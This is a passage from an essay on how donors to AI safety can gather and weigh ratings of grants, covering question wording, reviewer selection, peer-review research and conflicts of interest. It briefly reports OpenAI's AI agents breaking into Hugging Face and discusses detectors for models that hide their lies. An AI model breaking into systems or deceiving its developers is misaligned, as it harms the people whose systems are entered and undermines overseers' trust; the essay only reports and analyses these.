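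After the discussion, the researchers' ranges mostly overlapped. For the GovAI grant, the narrowest range was 48 to 90 and the widest was 0.1 to 1,000, while one researcher's went below zero, from −16 to 54. All six ranges include 48 to 54. But ranges this wide overlap easily, and one of 0.1 to 1,000 would overlap with almost anything. The researchers had also changed formats between the two stages, so the discussion may not fully explain the overlap. One of them had not attended it and only read the notes. The forms still produced mistakes. For the grant that funded Open Philanthropy's AI fellowships, one final entry had an impossible median of 35, below its range of 250 to 320.

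To save time, Sempere gave everyone a briefing that included some of his opinions. He recognized that these may have anchored the estimates, meaning that people started from his view and adjusted too little. He wasn't very worried, because he had written the briefing in good faith and some participants found it useful. But a donor wants to know what the raters themselves think, and a sincere briefing can still anchor them. It would be better to follow Sempere's suggestion for next time, which was to give out the facts first, collect everyone's estimates, and only then show the opinions. He also thought that the agreement at the end could have come from shared knowledge or from group pressure, and counted it as weak evidence of accuracy. A second group working independently would have been a better check.

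The experiment shows that a couple of minutes per grant isn't enough, though it doesn't show that relative estimates are useless. It also shows that a donor who collects only one estimate from each rater won't learn how unstable that estimate is. Asking each rater about two or three organizations a second time, in another format, takes a few minutes and gives some idea of the instability.

### Estimating the reduction in risk directly

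For important decisions, Sempere came to prefer spelling out each step to impact and estimating its probability. In a quick attempt for GovAI, he guessed a 12 percent chance that someone builds artificial general intelligence before 2030, a 30 percent chance that this happens in Britain if it does happen, and a 90 percent chance that DeepMind builds it in that case. He then supposed that GovAI's work raises the chance of a good outcome from 50 to 55 percent.

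Multiplying these gives 0.12 × 0.3 × 0.9 × 0.05 = 0.00162, a 0.162 percentage point reduction in risk. Sempere reported 0.081, apparently because he also multiplied by the 50 percent. When he replaced the single numbers with ranges, he reported 0.52, but the ranges he lists appear to give about 0.052. Errors like these are easy to make with small probabilities, and few people have an intuition for whether 0.05 or 0.5 is more reasonable. But readers can find the errors by redoing the arithmetic, which they couldn't do if Sempere had only rated GovAI eight out of ten.

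A reader can also dispute the steps. One commenter thought the estimate was too optimistic and pointed out that it left out field-building, which he considered GovAI's main route to impact. Sempere disagreed and replied that even a rough estimate was meaningful. He had already called his method for estimating the key number, the five-point improvement, very crude, and could imagine anything from under half a point to more than five.

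### Exchange rates between kinds of project

*Results of an informal survey on AI grantmaking* compares much more varied things, from journalists to government policy. A blogger asked readers with experience in AI alignment, and especially in grantmaking, how valuable each one was compared with a program like MATS producing one more technical alignment researcher. The blogger excluded 11 of the 61 people who answered, mostly for failing a comprehension question.

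One item was $1 million for a smart grantmaker who shares the respondent's values. The median answers implied that a researcher was worth $125,000, although individual answers varied widely. Other medians implied that improving US AI policy by 5 percentage points was worth the same as any of the following:

- about $8.1 million for the grantmaker
- 13 technical AI academics
- 32.5 good makers of explanatory videos
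- 93 typical policy staff

A critic found it absurd to put such a low value on better policy in a country that can make binding rules for all the leading AI companies. Another commenter replied that "5%" was "just very badly defined". He thought the video makers could easily achieve more than 5 percent if it meant an improvement on today's very low competence.

The survey did have a definition, which asked respondents to imagine the range of possible US policies shifting so that its center moved from the 50th percentile of outcomes to the 55th, judged by their own idea of a good outcome. The commenter agreed that this was better but still thought he would probably take the video makers, because he saw little difference between those percentiles. The definition leaves a problem, because a percentile gives an outcome's rank but not how much better it is than the one below. One respondent may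 think that moving from the 50th to the 55th percentile cuts the chance of catastrophe from 20 percent to 19.9 percent, while another thinks it cuts it to 18 percent. The second respondent is valuing an improvement twenty times larger, and the median combines the two valuations.

The common unit also had problems. Readers asked whether "creating" a researcher meant recruiting and retraining someone or everything that had gone into their education, and whether some items covered one year of work or a whole career. Someone involved with MATS noted that $100,000, the blogger's rounded figure for a researcher, was four to five times the actual cost of adding one more person to the program. Another reader objected that respondents had estimated the value of a typical graduate, and that the next person admitted would be worse. If the next graduate were worth only a quarter as much as a typical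 one, most or all of the apparent bargain in funding MATS would disappear. The person involved with MATS replied that mentors rarely compete for the same applicants, so a larger class need not be much weaker. No respondent estimated the value of the next graduate, so the survey can't settle this.

A reader who analyzed the answers found that people who valued one kind of policy work tended to value other kinds too, and the same was true of outreach and technical research. So respondents probably weren't answering at random, though, as the reader noted, that doesn't mean the values they gave were right. The blogger recommended using the results only as a very rough starting point, which seems fair.

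### A question to copy

The question below is about marginal value and assumes every organization gets the same amount of money, so the donor can compare the answers without dividing by cost. It needs a reference organization that all the raters think does at least some good, because a multiple of zero means nothing. The answers don't show whether the reference grant is worth making, so a donor with a lot of money at stake should also ask for a rough chain of probabilities like the one for GovAI.

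It is worth trying the wording on two people first and asking them to explain the question back. Soares wished he had done something similar with Dewey much earlier in the MIRI review. The dollar amounts and dates are only examples.

> [Organization] expects to raise $3 million for 2027. Suppose it receives another $500,000, which it plans to spend on [plan]. Compare what would happen with and without the extra money, taking into account what other funders, and anyone the organization hires, would have done otherwise. How much would the extra $500,000 lower the chance that AI kills more than a tenth of humanity before 2050? Answer on a scale where an extra $500,000 for [reference organization], spent on [its plan], scores 100. A reduction twice as large scores 200, no effect scores 0, and an increase in risk gets a negative number. Give one number, averaged over the ways things could turn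 out. For example, if you think the grant has a 20 percent chance of scoring 300 and an 80 percent chance of scoring 0, write 60. If you don't know enough about the organization to answer, leave this blank. In two or three sentences, explain how the money would lead to this change and which step you are least sure about.

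## Choosing between machine learning reviewers and AI safety insiders

Even a well-worded question gets a poor answer from someone who doesn't know the subject or has already made up their mind about it. Donors to AI safety mostly choose between insiders and mainstream machine learning reviewers, who have standing in machine learning or computer science but no particular tie to the AI safety community.

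### What each group notices

Suppose a lab claims it can detect a language model's lies with 95 percent accuracy by reading the model's internal activity. A machine learning reviewer would probably check whether the lab's test examples were too similar to its training examples, and whether a much simpler method does just as well. An insider would be more likely to ask whether the detector still works on a model that has learned to hide its lies, and whether any AI company would use it. A donor needs both sets of answers, because a company has nothing to adopt if the 95 percent comes from a flaw in the test, and even a flawless experiment is worth little if the detector fails on models that hide their lies.

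Machine learning reviewers also have some distance from the people they are judging, since they have no friends at the lab and don't share a funder with it. But some think an AI catastrophe is too far-fetched to plan for, and they will give every organization close to zero for relevance. Those scores reflect the reviewer's view of AI risk and don't help a donor compare organizations. Others may judge the work as they would a conference submission and reward whatever looks new and publishable, even though a careful replication or a dull piece of software that developers use could reduce risk more than a clever new method.

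Insiders know which problems are still open, what people have already tried and which results developers have adopted. But they also share assumptions, which can lead them to make the same mistakes. If most of them expect the main danger to come from models that deceive their developers, they will rate work on deception highly even if that expectation is wrong. Many of them also know one another, so a rater may be judging a former colleague or a future employer.

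Some raters don't fit neatly under either label. Yoshua Bengio is one of the best-known professors in machine learning, but he also founded an AI safety nonprofit, so a donor shouldn't count him as a mainstream reviewer. A panel of famous professors may not include any mainstream reviewers. The technical advisors in the MIRI review worked on AI safety, but most of them were outsiders to MIRI's kind of mathematics. So it helps to find out how close each rater's own research is to the work and whether the rater thinks AI could cause a catastrophe.

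Research on peer review provides more evidence on closeness than on beliefs about the risk. Two large studies of medical research grants measured the effect of closeness, and their results seem at first to contradict each other.

### Evidence that close reviewers favor their own area

In *Expertise versus Bias in Evaluation* (2017), the economist Danielle Li studied the committees that decide on medical research grants at the US National Institutes of Health (NIH). She found that reviewers were both better informed and more biased about projects in their own area.

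Li counted a reviewer as close to an applicant if the reviewer had cited the applicant's work in the previous five years. NIH already barred co-authors, colleagues and former advisors from discussing or voting on an application, so she was mostly measuring intellectual ties rather than friendships. Li's early draft, *Expertise vs. Bias in Evaluation* (2013), explains the method, which uses records of almost 100,000 applications.

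Better researchers get more citations, so Li couldn't just compare applicants who had close reviewers with applicants who had none. An average meeting had 17 permanent members, who served four-year terms, and 13 temporary ones. The permanent members had more influence, partly because each typically wrote the first assessment of eight to ten applications, while a temporary member wrote one or two. Li therefore compared applicants at the same meeting who had been cited by the same number of reviewers but by a different mix of permanent and temporary members. Two applicants who have each been cited by two reviewers are probably about equally good. If one applicant's two reviewers are both permanent and the other's are both temporary, the first has more influential reviewers, and Li could see how much that helped.

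Influential readers might help an application because they know the work is good, or because they like that kind of work regardless of quality. To tell these apart, Li needed a measure of quality for every application, including the rejected ones. She counted citations to papers that the applicant published on the same topic within about a year of the meeting. This works for rejected applications because NIH expects so much early evidence that researchers often apply with nearly finished work. Better information should help strong applications and hurt weak ones, while bias in favor of an area should help both.

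Li found evidence of both effects. In the draft, each additional permanent reviewer who had cited an applicant raised the applicant's chance of funding by 3.1 percent, for example from 20 percent to 20.6 percent. The published estimates are somewhat smaller. Committees were also better at telling strong applications from weak ones when close reviewers took part. Li estimated that excluding close reviewers would lower the average quality of funded projects by around 3 percent, according to the American Economic Association's *How can we make sure the best medical science gets funded?* (2017), a summary of the published paper with an interview.

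That advantage is modest, and Li wrote only that the benefits of expertise "weakly dominate" the costs of bias. Her result is a good reason to allow close reviewers, but it doesn't justify using only them.

For a donor to AI safety, Li's use of citations to measure quality is a bigger problem than the size of the effect. People who work on a topic may be good at predicting what others in the field will cite. If most insiders overrate the same agenda, they will recommend it for funding, write papers about it and cite one another's papers, and by Li's measure they will look well informed. The NIH data therefore support using insiders to predict which work the field will find useful, but they are much weaker evidence about whether insiders can predict which work will lower the risk from AI.

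Bias also does harm that an average of citations can miss. Li quotes a guide to NIH review in which a reviewer imagines sitting on a committee and believing, about his own specialty, that "if you're not doing neurotoxicology, you're not doing interesting science". Li told the American Economic Association that talented people without connections may choose not to enter a field that looks like a club. AI safety donors have reason to share this worry, because a new group with an unfamiliar approach is the least likely to have a reviewer who already knows and likes its work.

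### Evidence that close reviewers are harsher

Boudreau, Guinan and colleagues (2016), in *Looking Across and Looking Beyond the Knowledge Frontier*, ran an experiment at a US medical school. The school held a competition for ideas about endocrine (hormone-related) disease, which drew 150 single-author proposals averaging about six pages. The 12 best won $2,500 each and helped shape a later round of $1 million in research grants.

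The researchers recruited 142 evaluators from the school's own faculty. About a third had published on the disease area, a third had written a paper with someone who had, and a third had no link to it. Each evaluator scored 15 randomly assigned proposals from 1 to 10 for their likely impact on patients, care or research. This produced 2,130 scores, or about 14 per proposal. The evaluators didn't know who had written the proposals or who else was scoring them, and they never met to discuss them.

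The researchers measured closeness by comparing standard medical keywords, which a trained librarian assigned to each proposal, with the keywords on each evaluator's own papers. The evaluators closest to a proposal scored it an estimated 1.1 points lower than the most distant evaluators did, or 0.86 points lower after adjusting for some people being harsher than others in general. Both differences are large given that the standard deviation of all the scores (a measure of their typical spread) was 2.6 points.

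Boudreau and colleagues thought the best explanation for the lower scores from close evaluators was that experts notice more, and most of what they notice in a short proposal is problems. A distant reader can see why a new treatment would be valuable, while a specialist can also see why the first experiment will probably fail. At least two other explanations are possible, but the data didn't fit them. If close evaluators were marking down their rivals, the penalty would probably have jumped for the very closest work or varied with the evaluator's seniority, and it did neither. If distant evaluators were simply guessing, their scores should have varied more, and they didn't.

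*Tough Crowd*, a news report by Krisch, describes a similar finding from another study of peer review, in which the harshest critiques often came from the reviewers who knew the field best. It adds that seniority may also affect how experts judge.

A harsher score isn't necessarily more accurate, and the experiment didn't measure how good the proposals really were. There is only indirect evidence that the specialists' judgment was better. When Boudreau and colleagues ranked the 150 proposals using only the closest evaluators, the average proposal moved about 32 places from its rank using all its evaluators. Some of this must be noise, because fewer scores make a less stable ranking. But when the researchers removed some of the noise from the specialists' scores, the two rankings of the best proposals differed more, as one would expect if specialists can see differences among strong proposals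 that other readers miss.

The experiment also bears on the worry that mainstream reviewers reward novelty. The researchers measured a proposal's novelty by the share of its keyword pairs that had never appeared together in about 21 million earlier articles. Scores rose with novelty up to a point, but the most novel fifth of proposals did worse. If AI safety reviewers behave the same way, they will favor a new variation on a familiar method and mark down an unfamiliar agenda.

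This second result is less secure. The researchers could assign evaluators at random, but they couldn't make a proposal more or less novel while keeping everything else the same, so they adjusted for each proposal's topic, its author's record and features such as the number of figures. The estimated gap between the least and most novel proposals was 2.7 points with these adjustments but only 0.25 points without them, small enough to be due to chance. The researchers also couldn't rule out that highly novel proposals really are worse on average.

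### Why the two studies point in different directions

Li and the Boudreau team both used the idea of closeness, but they measured different relationships in very different settings.

| | Li | Boudreau and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Who counts as close | A reviewer who had cited the applicant | An evaluator whose papers covered similar topics to the proposal |
| Names | Reviewers knew who was applying | Evaluators did not know the authors |
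| Discussion | A committee met to discuss applications | Evaluators worked alone |
| Outcome | The committee's decision | Each evaluator's own score |
| Effect of closeness | A slightly better chance of funding | A score about one point lower out of 10 |

A reviewer who has cited an applicant has usually found the applicant's work useful, whereas an evaluator who only works on the same topic might think the applicant's whole approach is a mistake. Li's close reviewers were therefore more likely to be sympathetic from the start. They also knew whose application they were reading and could argue for it in front of the committee. Boudreau and colleagues said that visible names and committee discussion made Li's earlier results hard to compare with theirs.

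The same specialist might even find more faults than anyone else while reading alone, then argue in the meeting that their specialty deserves more money. Li couldn't check this, because NIH destroyed the individual scores after each meeting.

Most donors to AI safety are closer to Li's setting. Raters know which organization they are judging, because any detailed description of Redwood Research's work, for example, would reveal its name. They have often read and cited the organization's papers, and they may discuss it with other raters. Insiders in these conditions will probably be somewhat generous to work like their own. But a specialist who reads an anonymous paper alone will probably be stricter than a generalist.

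A score depends partly on who gives it. Suppose two organizations are equally good. Three specialists give the first an average score of 6, while three people from distant fields give the second an average of 7. A donor who funds everything above 6.5 will fund only the second because of how the raters were assigned. The easiest solution is to have every rater score every organization. If that would take too long, each organization should at least get the same mix of specialists and raters from distant fields.

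Neither study included a reviewer comparable to a machine learning professor who rejects the idea of catastrophic AI. All the reviewers could agree that endocrine disease exists and that treating it would be good. The studies are useful evidence about expertise and loyalty to a specialty, but they don't show how much doubts about the whole problem would change a reviewer's scores.

### A mixed panel in 2015

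The Future of Life Institute (FLI), a nonprofit concerned with risks from powerful technologies, faced that problem in 2015, when it ran an early grants competition in AI safety. It invited researchers to propose projects that would help keep AI "robust and beneficial", and funded 37 of them. Open Philanthropy contributed $1,186,000, partly because it hoped to get more involved in choosing the projects, according to its *April 2017 Update on Grant to the Future of Life Institute* (2017).

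Dario Amodei, one of Open Philanthropy's scientific advisors, joined the review panel. Near the end of the first round, he argued that 11 proposals should advance to the second, and 10 did. The panel eventually funded four of the 10 and rejected four, and the other two were either rejected or withdrawn. Open Philanthropy believed, but wasn't certain, that none of the 10 would have advanced without him.

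If that is right, one safety-minded panelist rescued four proposals that the panel went on to fund. Open Philanthropy took this as a sign that Amodei's presence was probably beneficial, and the two staff members most involved also thought so after attending the panel's meetings. This is reasonable evidence, but it has two problems. Amodei was still on the panel in the second round, so his support may have helped the same proposals again. And by the time he made his case, Open Philanthropy had told FLI that it might contribute money. His arguments may have persuaded the other panelists, or they may have seen little reason to refuse a possible funder.

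Open Philanthropy didn't publish the share of the other second-round proposals that the panel funded. If that share was also 40 percent, the panel considered Amodei's choices as good as the ones it had picked without him, but if it was 80 percent, the panel considered his clearly weaker.

Some applicants worried about who was on the panel, and Open Philanthropy's advisors passed those concerns on to FLI. A donor who wants good researchers to apply has to think about how the panel looks to them as well as how accurately it judges.

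Open Philanthropy reviewed the projects after they had been running for about a year and a half. Daniel Dewey thought four were particularly likely to help the field grow. Another nine looked promising enough that Open Philanthropy might have funded them itself, and seemed unlikely to have happened without the competition. Together, these 13 made up about a third of the 37 projects. Eight other grants went to people or groups in the effective altruism community who would probably have done something similar anyway. Dewey had little confidence in these judgments because nobody had evaluated the projects in depth. He had also helped FLI run the competition before joining Open Philanthropy, so he was not a neutral judge.

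In hindsight, Open Philanthropy was more worried about proposals that mentioned AI safety but continued work the researchers would have done anyway. The small size of the grants may have encouraged this. Many projects received an average of about $60,000 a year for three years, which Open Philanthropy expected would not cover even one graduate student. A professor who can't hire anyone new with a grant is likely to spend it on work already under way.

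Either group of raters would struggle to catch relabeled work on its own. An insider can see that a project doesn't address any open safety problem, but may not know what the professor was already planning. A machine learning reviewer from the same subfield may recognize the project as the obvious next step after the professor's last three papers without knowing whether it matters for safety. A donor can ask the machine learning reviewer, "What would this group probably have worked on without the grant?" and ask the insider, "Which open safety problem would this project help to solve?" If the reviewer says the group would have done the same work anyway, the grant may add little, even if the insider gives a convincing answer.

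### Mixed panels today

The UK government's Alignment Project more recently tried to combine the two kinds of expertise by putting machine learning professors and Redwood's chief executive on the same advisory board. But the board apparently didn't score the applications, so its mix of members shows little about whose opinions decided the grants.

When each group reviews applications also matters. The Alignment Project judged relevance in its first screening, which rejected most applicants, and Amodei probably made the most difference at the same stage of the 2015 competition. A donor with only a few hours of an insider's time should therefore use some of it on the first screening, including checking a sample of the rejected applications. Detailed technical review can wait for the shortlist.

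Smaller donors rarely run anything so elaborate, and many just ask people they know in AI safety. This is a fine way to find organizations worth a closer look, but a poor way to judge whether an organization's experiments are sound, because the people they ask may be relying on its reputation like everyone else.

### Which group to ask which question

| Question | Best raters | Main risk |
|---|---|---|
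| Is the technical work sound? | Machine learning reviewers who use the same methods | Specialists may score more harshly than generalists |
| Would success reduce the risk from AI? | Insiders from several different agendas | They may share a mistaken assumption |
| Is the project likely to succeed? | Machine learning reviewers on the experiments, insiders on whether developers would use the results | One group may answer for both steps |
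| Would the researchers have done it anyway? | Machine learning reviewers who know their earlier work | Reviewers may also be competitors |
| What would more money add? | Insiders who know the organization's plans and other funders' intentions | They may hope to work there or share its funders |

To judge relevance, a donor should choose insiders who disagree about which agendas are promising. Three people who all work on AI control will probably give similar answers about a control project, and the donor will learn less from the third than from someone who thinks control is a distraction. The donor would also benefit from asking one machine learning reviewer who takes the risk seriously but has no ties to the community. That person can question assumptions that insiders have stopped noticing, without rejecting every project on the grounds that the risk isn't serious.

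A reviewer who doubts the risk can still give useful answers if the donor states the assumption in the question. For the lie detector, the donor could write: "Suppose some future models try to hide their lies from their developers. How likely is this method to still detect most of those lies?" A skeptic can answer that without agreeing that such models will exist. The donor should ask separately how likely the reviewer thinks such models are. If one question covers both, a low score could mean either that the method is bad or that the reviewer thinks nobody will need it.

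A former regulator or legislative aide is a more natural outside reviewer for a policy organization than a machine learning professor. The professor can check a report's claims about AI systems, but the regulator or aide can better judge whether anyone in government could use the report. Training programs need another kind of outsider, such as someone who has hired junior researchers and can tell whether the graduates are any good.

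## Handling conflicts of interest and in-group bias

Insiders may be judging people they have worked with, started projects with or lived with. A donor who excluded every rater with a tie to the organization might have few well-informed raters left.

A rater has a conflict of interest if the rater, or someone close to them, could gain or lose from the rating. The organization's employees, shareholders and grantees have money at stake, as does anyone who competes with it for funding. Co-authors share credit for the work under review. Friends, housemates and romantic partners may have no money at stake, but they will have to face the person they rated.

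In-group bias is the tendency to favor people who share one's views or community, even with nothing to gain. A rater who has never met a lab's founder may trust her because she worries about the same scenarios and reads the same blogs. A disclosure form that asks about jobs, shares and relationships won't reveal this bias, because the rater has none of these to declare.

### Open Philanthropy's grant to OpenAI

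In March 2017, Open Philanthropy announced a three-year, $30 million grant to OpenAI, then a nonprofit (Open Philanthropy, 2017). Holden Karnofsky, Open Philanthropy's executive director, would join OpenAI's board and oversee its safety and governance work with one other board member.

Open Philanthropy disclosed several ties at the end of the announcement. Dario Amodei and Paul Christiano, two of its technical advisors in the MIRI review, were researchers at OpenAI and lived in the same house as Karnofsky. Karnofsky was also engaged to Amodei's sister Daniela.

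These ties mattered because the advisors' opinions were part of the case for the grant. Open Philanthropy wanted to work closely with an organization that was trying to build transformative AI, was advancing the state of the art and employed top researchers. It thought OpenAI and DeepMind fitted best, "based in large part on the views of our technical advisors". So two advisors paid by OpenAI may well have influenced its selection. The choice of these two labs looks reasonable in hindsight, and Open Philanthropy also talked to other AI labs and safety groups. But it didn't mention any recusals, or any review by people without ties to OpenAI.

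Open Philanthropy expected most of the benefit to come from the partnership with OpenAI rather than the money. Karnofsky planned to visit about once a week and to encourage alignment research and planning for future policy problems. Open Philanthropy thought that if transformative AI arrived within 20 years, OpenAI would probably have far more influence than groups that worked only on reducing risk. It also called OpenAI's leaders "highly value-aligned" with itself, though it expected some disagreements. A funder can reasonably want partners who share its values, but in-group bias is also most likely when it judges such partners.

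Hoffman (2017), in *An OpenAI board seat is surprisingly expensive*, argued that Open Philanthropy's $30 million was too little to matter much to OpenAI, so OpenAI must have wanted the funder's endorsement. He worried that later donors would see OpenAI and other safety groups on the same funder's list and assume that everyone approved of OpenAI. One commenter, who disclosed a friendship with the person who most closely linked the two organizations, saw no evidence that OpenAI needed the endorsement, since it already had money, famous founders and all the talent it wanted. Hoffman's objection does not depend on personal ties, such as the shared house, but later critics paid more attention to them. One wanted objective third parties to reassess every major decision that Karnofsky and Christiano had been part of, and another reader asked who would count as completely objective.

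*What happened to the OpenPhil OpenAI board seat* includes a defense by someone close to the funder, who had reread messages from 2016 and talked to Karnofsky. The defender put the chance that OpenAI needed the grant to get started at effectively zero, and thought it more likely that without the grant, OpenAI would have raised its next round sooner or its first donors would have given more. Karnofsky had encouraged OpenAI's leaders to spend time on safety and governance, but the defender conceded that a single board member's influence is hard to establish. The defense is informed, but it relies on the memories of people who were involved in the grant.

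Karnofsky later left OpenAI's board, citing a potential conflict because Daniela Amodei, by then his wife, had helped found Anthropic, a competitor. Open Philanthropy still had a connection to the board through Helen Toner, its former analyst. But it had justified the grant mainly by Karnofsky's involvement, which ended because of a relationship it had disclosed at the start. Donors who ask about conflicts usually worry about the current decision, but a personal tie can also cause problems years later.

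In August 2017, five months after the announcement, Open Philanthropy stopped publishing such relationships by default and removed most of the old disclosures from its website. Its *Relationship Disclosure Policy* explains that some disclosures had seemed to intrude unnecessarily on the privacy of staff and grantees. Open Philanthropy left a few in place if people had already discussed them publicly or if readers needed them to understand the case for a grant. Investigators still had to disclose relevant ties to the people who approved grants. Open Philanthropy didn't want to rule out grants involving such ties, because it thought it would lose some of its best opportunities.

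The privacy argument is reasonable, especially for grantees, who may not have agreed to have their relationships published. It is also easier to accept from a funder that mainly advises two wealthy people, because they can ask about conflicts privately, although other donors who copy the funder's choices can't.

### How much a tie raises scores

Nobody has measured how much personal ties affect ratings in AI safety. The best-known evidence comes from medical research in Sweden. *Nepotism and sexism in peer-review* (Wennerås and Wold, 1997) examined 114 applicants for 20 research fellowships. The Swedish Medical Research Council refused to release the reviewers' scores until a court ruled that they were public documents.

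Five reviewers scored each applicant from 0 to 4 on competence, methods and relevance. The council multiplied each reviewer's three scores and averaged the five products. If an applicant had ties to a committee member, the council recorded this and barred that member from scoring the applicant.

Applicants with such a tie still got 0.22 points more for competence than applicants of the same sex with a similar publication record. Men's advantage over equally productive women was almost the same size. The average man scored 2.46 for competence, so an extra 0.22 would raise his final score by about 9 percent if his other scores stayed the same. Most committees picked only one to three people, so an increase of that size could easily decide who won.

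An applicant without a tie needed the equivalent of roughly three extra papers in *Nature* or *Science* to make up for it. This estimate is very uncertain because only about 14 applicants had a tie, and the 95 percent confidence interval runs from a little over one paper to more than four.

Wennerås and Wold considered the objection that applicants with ties had trained in better labs. These applicants did have stronger publication records on average, but the 0.22-point bonus was in addition to what those records earned them. A publication record leaves out some things that colleagues know, such as how an unfinished experiment is going, so part of the bonus could still reflect real ability. But the member with the tie didn't score the applicant, so the bonus came from the other reviewers. Wennerås and Wold thought these reviewers were being generous to people associated with their peers,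 which barring one person from voting does little to prevent.

In a 2008 follow-up study of Swedish medical grants, Sandström and Hällsten also found that applicants with a tie to a reviewer got higher scores.

Severin, Martins and colleagues (2020) examined a different kind of tie in a larger study, *Gender and other potential biases in peer review*, which covered 38,250 reviews of 12,294 applications to the Swiss National Science Foundation. Reviewers nominated by the applicants gave higher scores than reviewers chosen by the foundation. According to an earlier version, *Potential bias in peer review of grant applications*, adjusting for other differences between the reviews barely changed this gap. Reviewers at Swiss institutions were harsher than reviewers abroad, so being from the same country did not make them more generous. The higher scores from nominated reviewers give donors a reason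 to be careful with references that an organization has picked.

None of these studies shows how much a donor should subtract from a friend's score. A fixed penalty would also discard some of the better information that Li found close reviewers bring.

### Disclosure, recusal and outside raters

The Long-Term Future Fund (LTFF) had to deal with this problem because its managers often knew the applicants. One of its managers published a draft, the *LTFF Conflict of Interest Policy*, and asked for comments. It is unusually specific:

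| Tie to the applicant | Rule in the draft |
|---|---|
| Romantic relationship, current or ended less than a year ago | Sufficient reason for recusal |
| Close family | Sufficient reason for recusal |
| Substantial romantic relationship that ended more than a year ago | Disclose publicly |
| Shared home | Disclose publicly |
| Partner or very close friend works for the applicant | Disclose publicly |
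| Close friendship, about four hours a month together | Disclose |
| Joint project involving $10,000 or 50 hours of work | Disclose |
| Ordinary friendship | No rule |

A separate draft policy covered managers who worked for the applicant, had done so in the past year, sat on its board or had a substantial financial interest in it. They could not propose the grant, argue for it or take part in the decision, but they could answer colleagues' questions neutrally.

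Under these rules, Amodei and Christiano would have had to stay out of a decision about OpenAI. Karnofsky could have taken part after disclosing his living arrangements, unless the fund counted his future brother-in-law as close family. A commenter on the draft thought this was too lax and wanted recusal for close friends and current collaborators.

Disclosing conflicts of interest keeps all the raters and takes almost no effort. But a donor who learns that a rater lives with a grantee still doesn't know how much to discount the rating. Some readers also thought that mentioning sexual relationships and drug use would put donors off. The drafter replied that romantic relationships had led to more than half of the conflict-related abuses of power they had seen, and that the vaguer policies in force at the time had failed to address these relationships.

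A manager who is recused from voting because of a conflict of interest can still explain the project to the others. Usually only one or two of the LTFF's part-time managers knew enough to assess a given grant, and the whole group could rarely spend more than an hour on it. The drafter feared that the others would have to take the recused manager's word, so that this manager would still be making the decision while the record showed other people's votes. A critic replied that the other managers should investigate for themselves. They should for a large grant, but investigating a small one might take more time than it is worth.

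If the conflicted person also leaves the discussion, the others can't simply defer to them, but the group loses what that person knows. In the drafter's experience, a grant became much less likely when its best-informed supporter withdrew. Strict recusal also discourages grantmakers from working closely with promising projects, because the more they help a project, the less they can say in its favor. The Survival and Flourishing Fund's process reduces this problem, because other evaluators can recommend money for an organization even when one of them is recused.

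Outside raters have less reason to be generous, but they need time to learn the context, and everyone qualified to judge an unusual research agenda may already have ties to the organization. Outside raters may also be less independent than they look if someone with a conflict of interest suggested them.

Several people suggested that the fund compromise by giving a conflicted member's vote less weight or by letting a third party decide what to do about each tie. Coefficient Giving's *Conflict of Interest Policy* takes the second approach. Grant investigators list their relationships and financial interests at least once a year, including close friends, former employers and mentors. The legal team then recommends telling the other approvers, bringing in an independent reviewer or having the investigator withdraw, depending on how strong the conflict is and whether a suitable replacement exists.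 Coefficient Giving now generally discourages staff from joining grantees' boards, so a grant like the one to OpenAI would be an exception. It suggests that staff attend board meetings as observers or give detailed feedback instead.

Smaller donors have no legal team, but they can split up the job of a rater who has a conflict of interest. That rater writes down the facts that matter and how to check them, but gives no score. Somebody else checks the two or three most important facts, and the remaining raters use the facts to score the organization. This keeps most of the conflicted rater's knowledge. That rater still chooses which facts to mention, so the donor should ask them directly about the organization's worst failure.

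### Raters with stakes in AI companies

Shares in AI companies have become so valuable that people now worry more about conflicts of interest from owning them than from sharing a house. In *Coefficient Giving’s CEO on Silicon Valley $40 billion philanthropy boom*, Smith (2026) reports an estimate that the planned stock market listings of Anthropic and OpenAI would create $370 billion in new philanthropic assets. Many people expect Coefficient Giving to direct much of this money. Its chief executive, Alexander Berger, told Smith that the organization is "definitely not the Anthropic Foundation".

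Karnofsky joined Anthropic's staff in January 2025. *Who Funds the Watchdogs*, a newsletter article from June 2026, found no evidence that his job had influenced Coefficient Giving's grants, but objected that no mechanism ensured it couldn't. This objection is too strong, since investigators who are close friends of his would have to disclose the friendship. But the rules don't cover investigators who merely admire him or trust Anthropic more than its competitors.

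The same article criticizes the funding of SaferAI, an organization that scores AI companies on their safety practices and consistently ranks Anthropic first. According to the article, SaferAI's main funder is Jaan Tallinn, who led an early investment round in Anthropic, and an Anthropic researcher advises SaferAI on projects that include the ratings method. However, SaferAI has lowered Anthropic's score from 2.2 to the equivalent of 1.7 out of 5. Lowering the score counts against simple favoritism, but a biased rater could also lower a score by less than the evidence called for. The article itself needs some care, because it puts Coefficient Giving's total giving at about $336 million, while Smith reports $7 billion.

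TNW's *The nonprofit that investigated OpenAI’s rogue agents runs on a $36m grant* raises a broader concern about how outside scrutiny is funded. After OpenAI's AI agents broke into Hugging Face in July 2026, OpenAI brought in Redwood Research as one of two outside investigators of the incident at the model-sharing site. Redwood depends on philanthropy, and much of the next wave of philanthropic money will come from shares in the companies that such groups examine. If those shares fell sharply, the budget for outside scrutiny would fall too. The concern is mostly about the future, since Coefficient Giving's money has so far come mainly from a Facebook fortune.

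To see how a stake might affect a rating, suppose a rater owns $2 million of Anthropic shares and is judging a group that campaigns for stricter AI laws. If the rater thinks the laws would cut Anthropic's value by 1 percent, they would expect to lose $20,000 if the group succeeded. Anthropic's co-founders have pledged to give away 80 percent of their wealth, which reduces their personal stake, but people who plan to donate their shares may still want them to be worth more.

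A rater can also have a stake without owning any shares. *Incoming money integrity and collective action problems* warns that groups hoping for donations from Anthropic's staff may be tempted to raise money dishonestly. A rater whose organization is seeking those donations has a reason to rate projects the staff like too generously. So a donor should ask raters about expected donations and job applications as well as current shares and salaries.

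### A test for in-group bias

A donor can look for the effect of raters' ties to organizations by comparing how different groups of raters score the same organizations. Suppose well-known members of the AI safety community founded a lab called Cedar, while few people in that community have met the members of Elm, a university group. All the raters score both out of 10.

| Raters | Cedar | Elm | Cedar's lead |
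|---|---|---|---|
| Insiders with personal ties to Cedar | 8.5 | 6.0 | 2.5 |
| Insiders with no ties to either lab | 7.5 | 6.0 | 1.5 |
| Outsiders with no ties to either lab | 6.0 | 5.5 | 0.5 |

Cedar's lead, shown in the last column, matters more than its score alone because some groups rate every organization more generously. The lead is 2.5 points among raters with personal ties, 1.5 among community members without ties, and 0.5 among raters outside the community. Checking only for conflicts of interest would have missed the gap between community members and outsiders. With two or three raters in each row, gaps of this size could easily be chance, so a small panel can only suggest where to look for bias.

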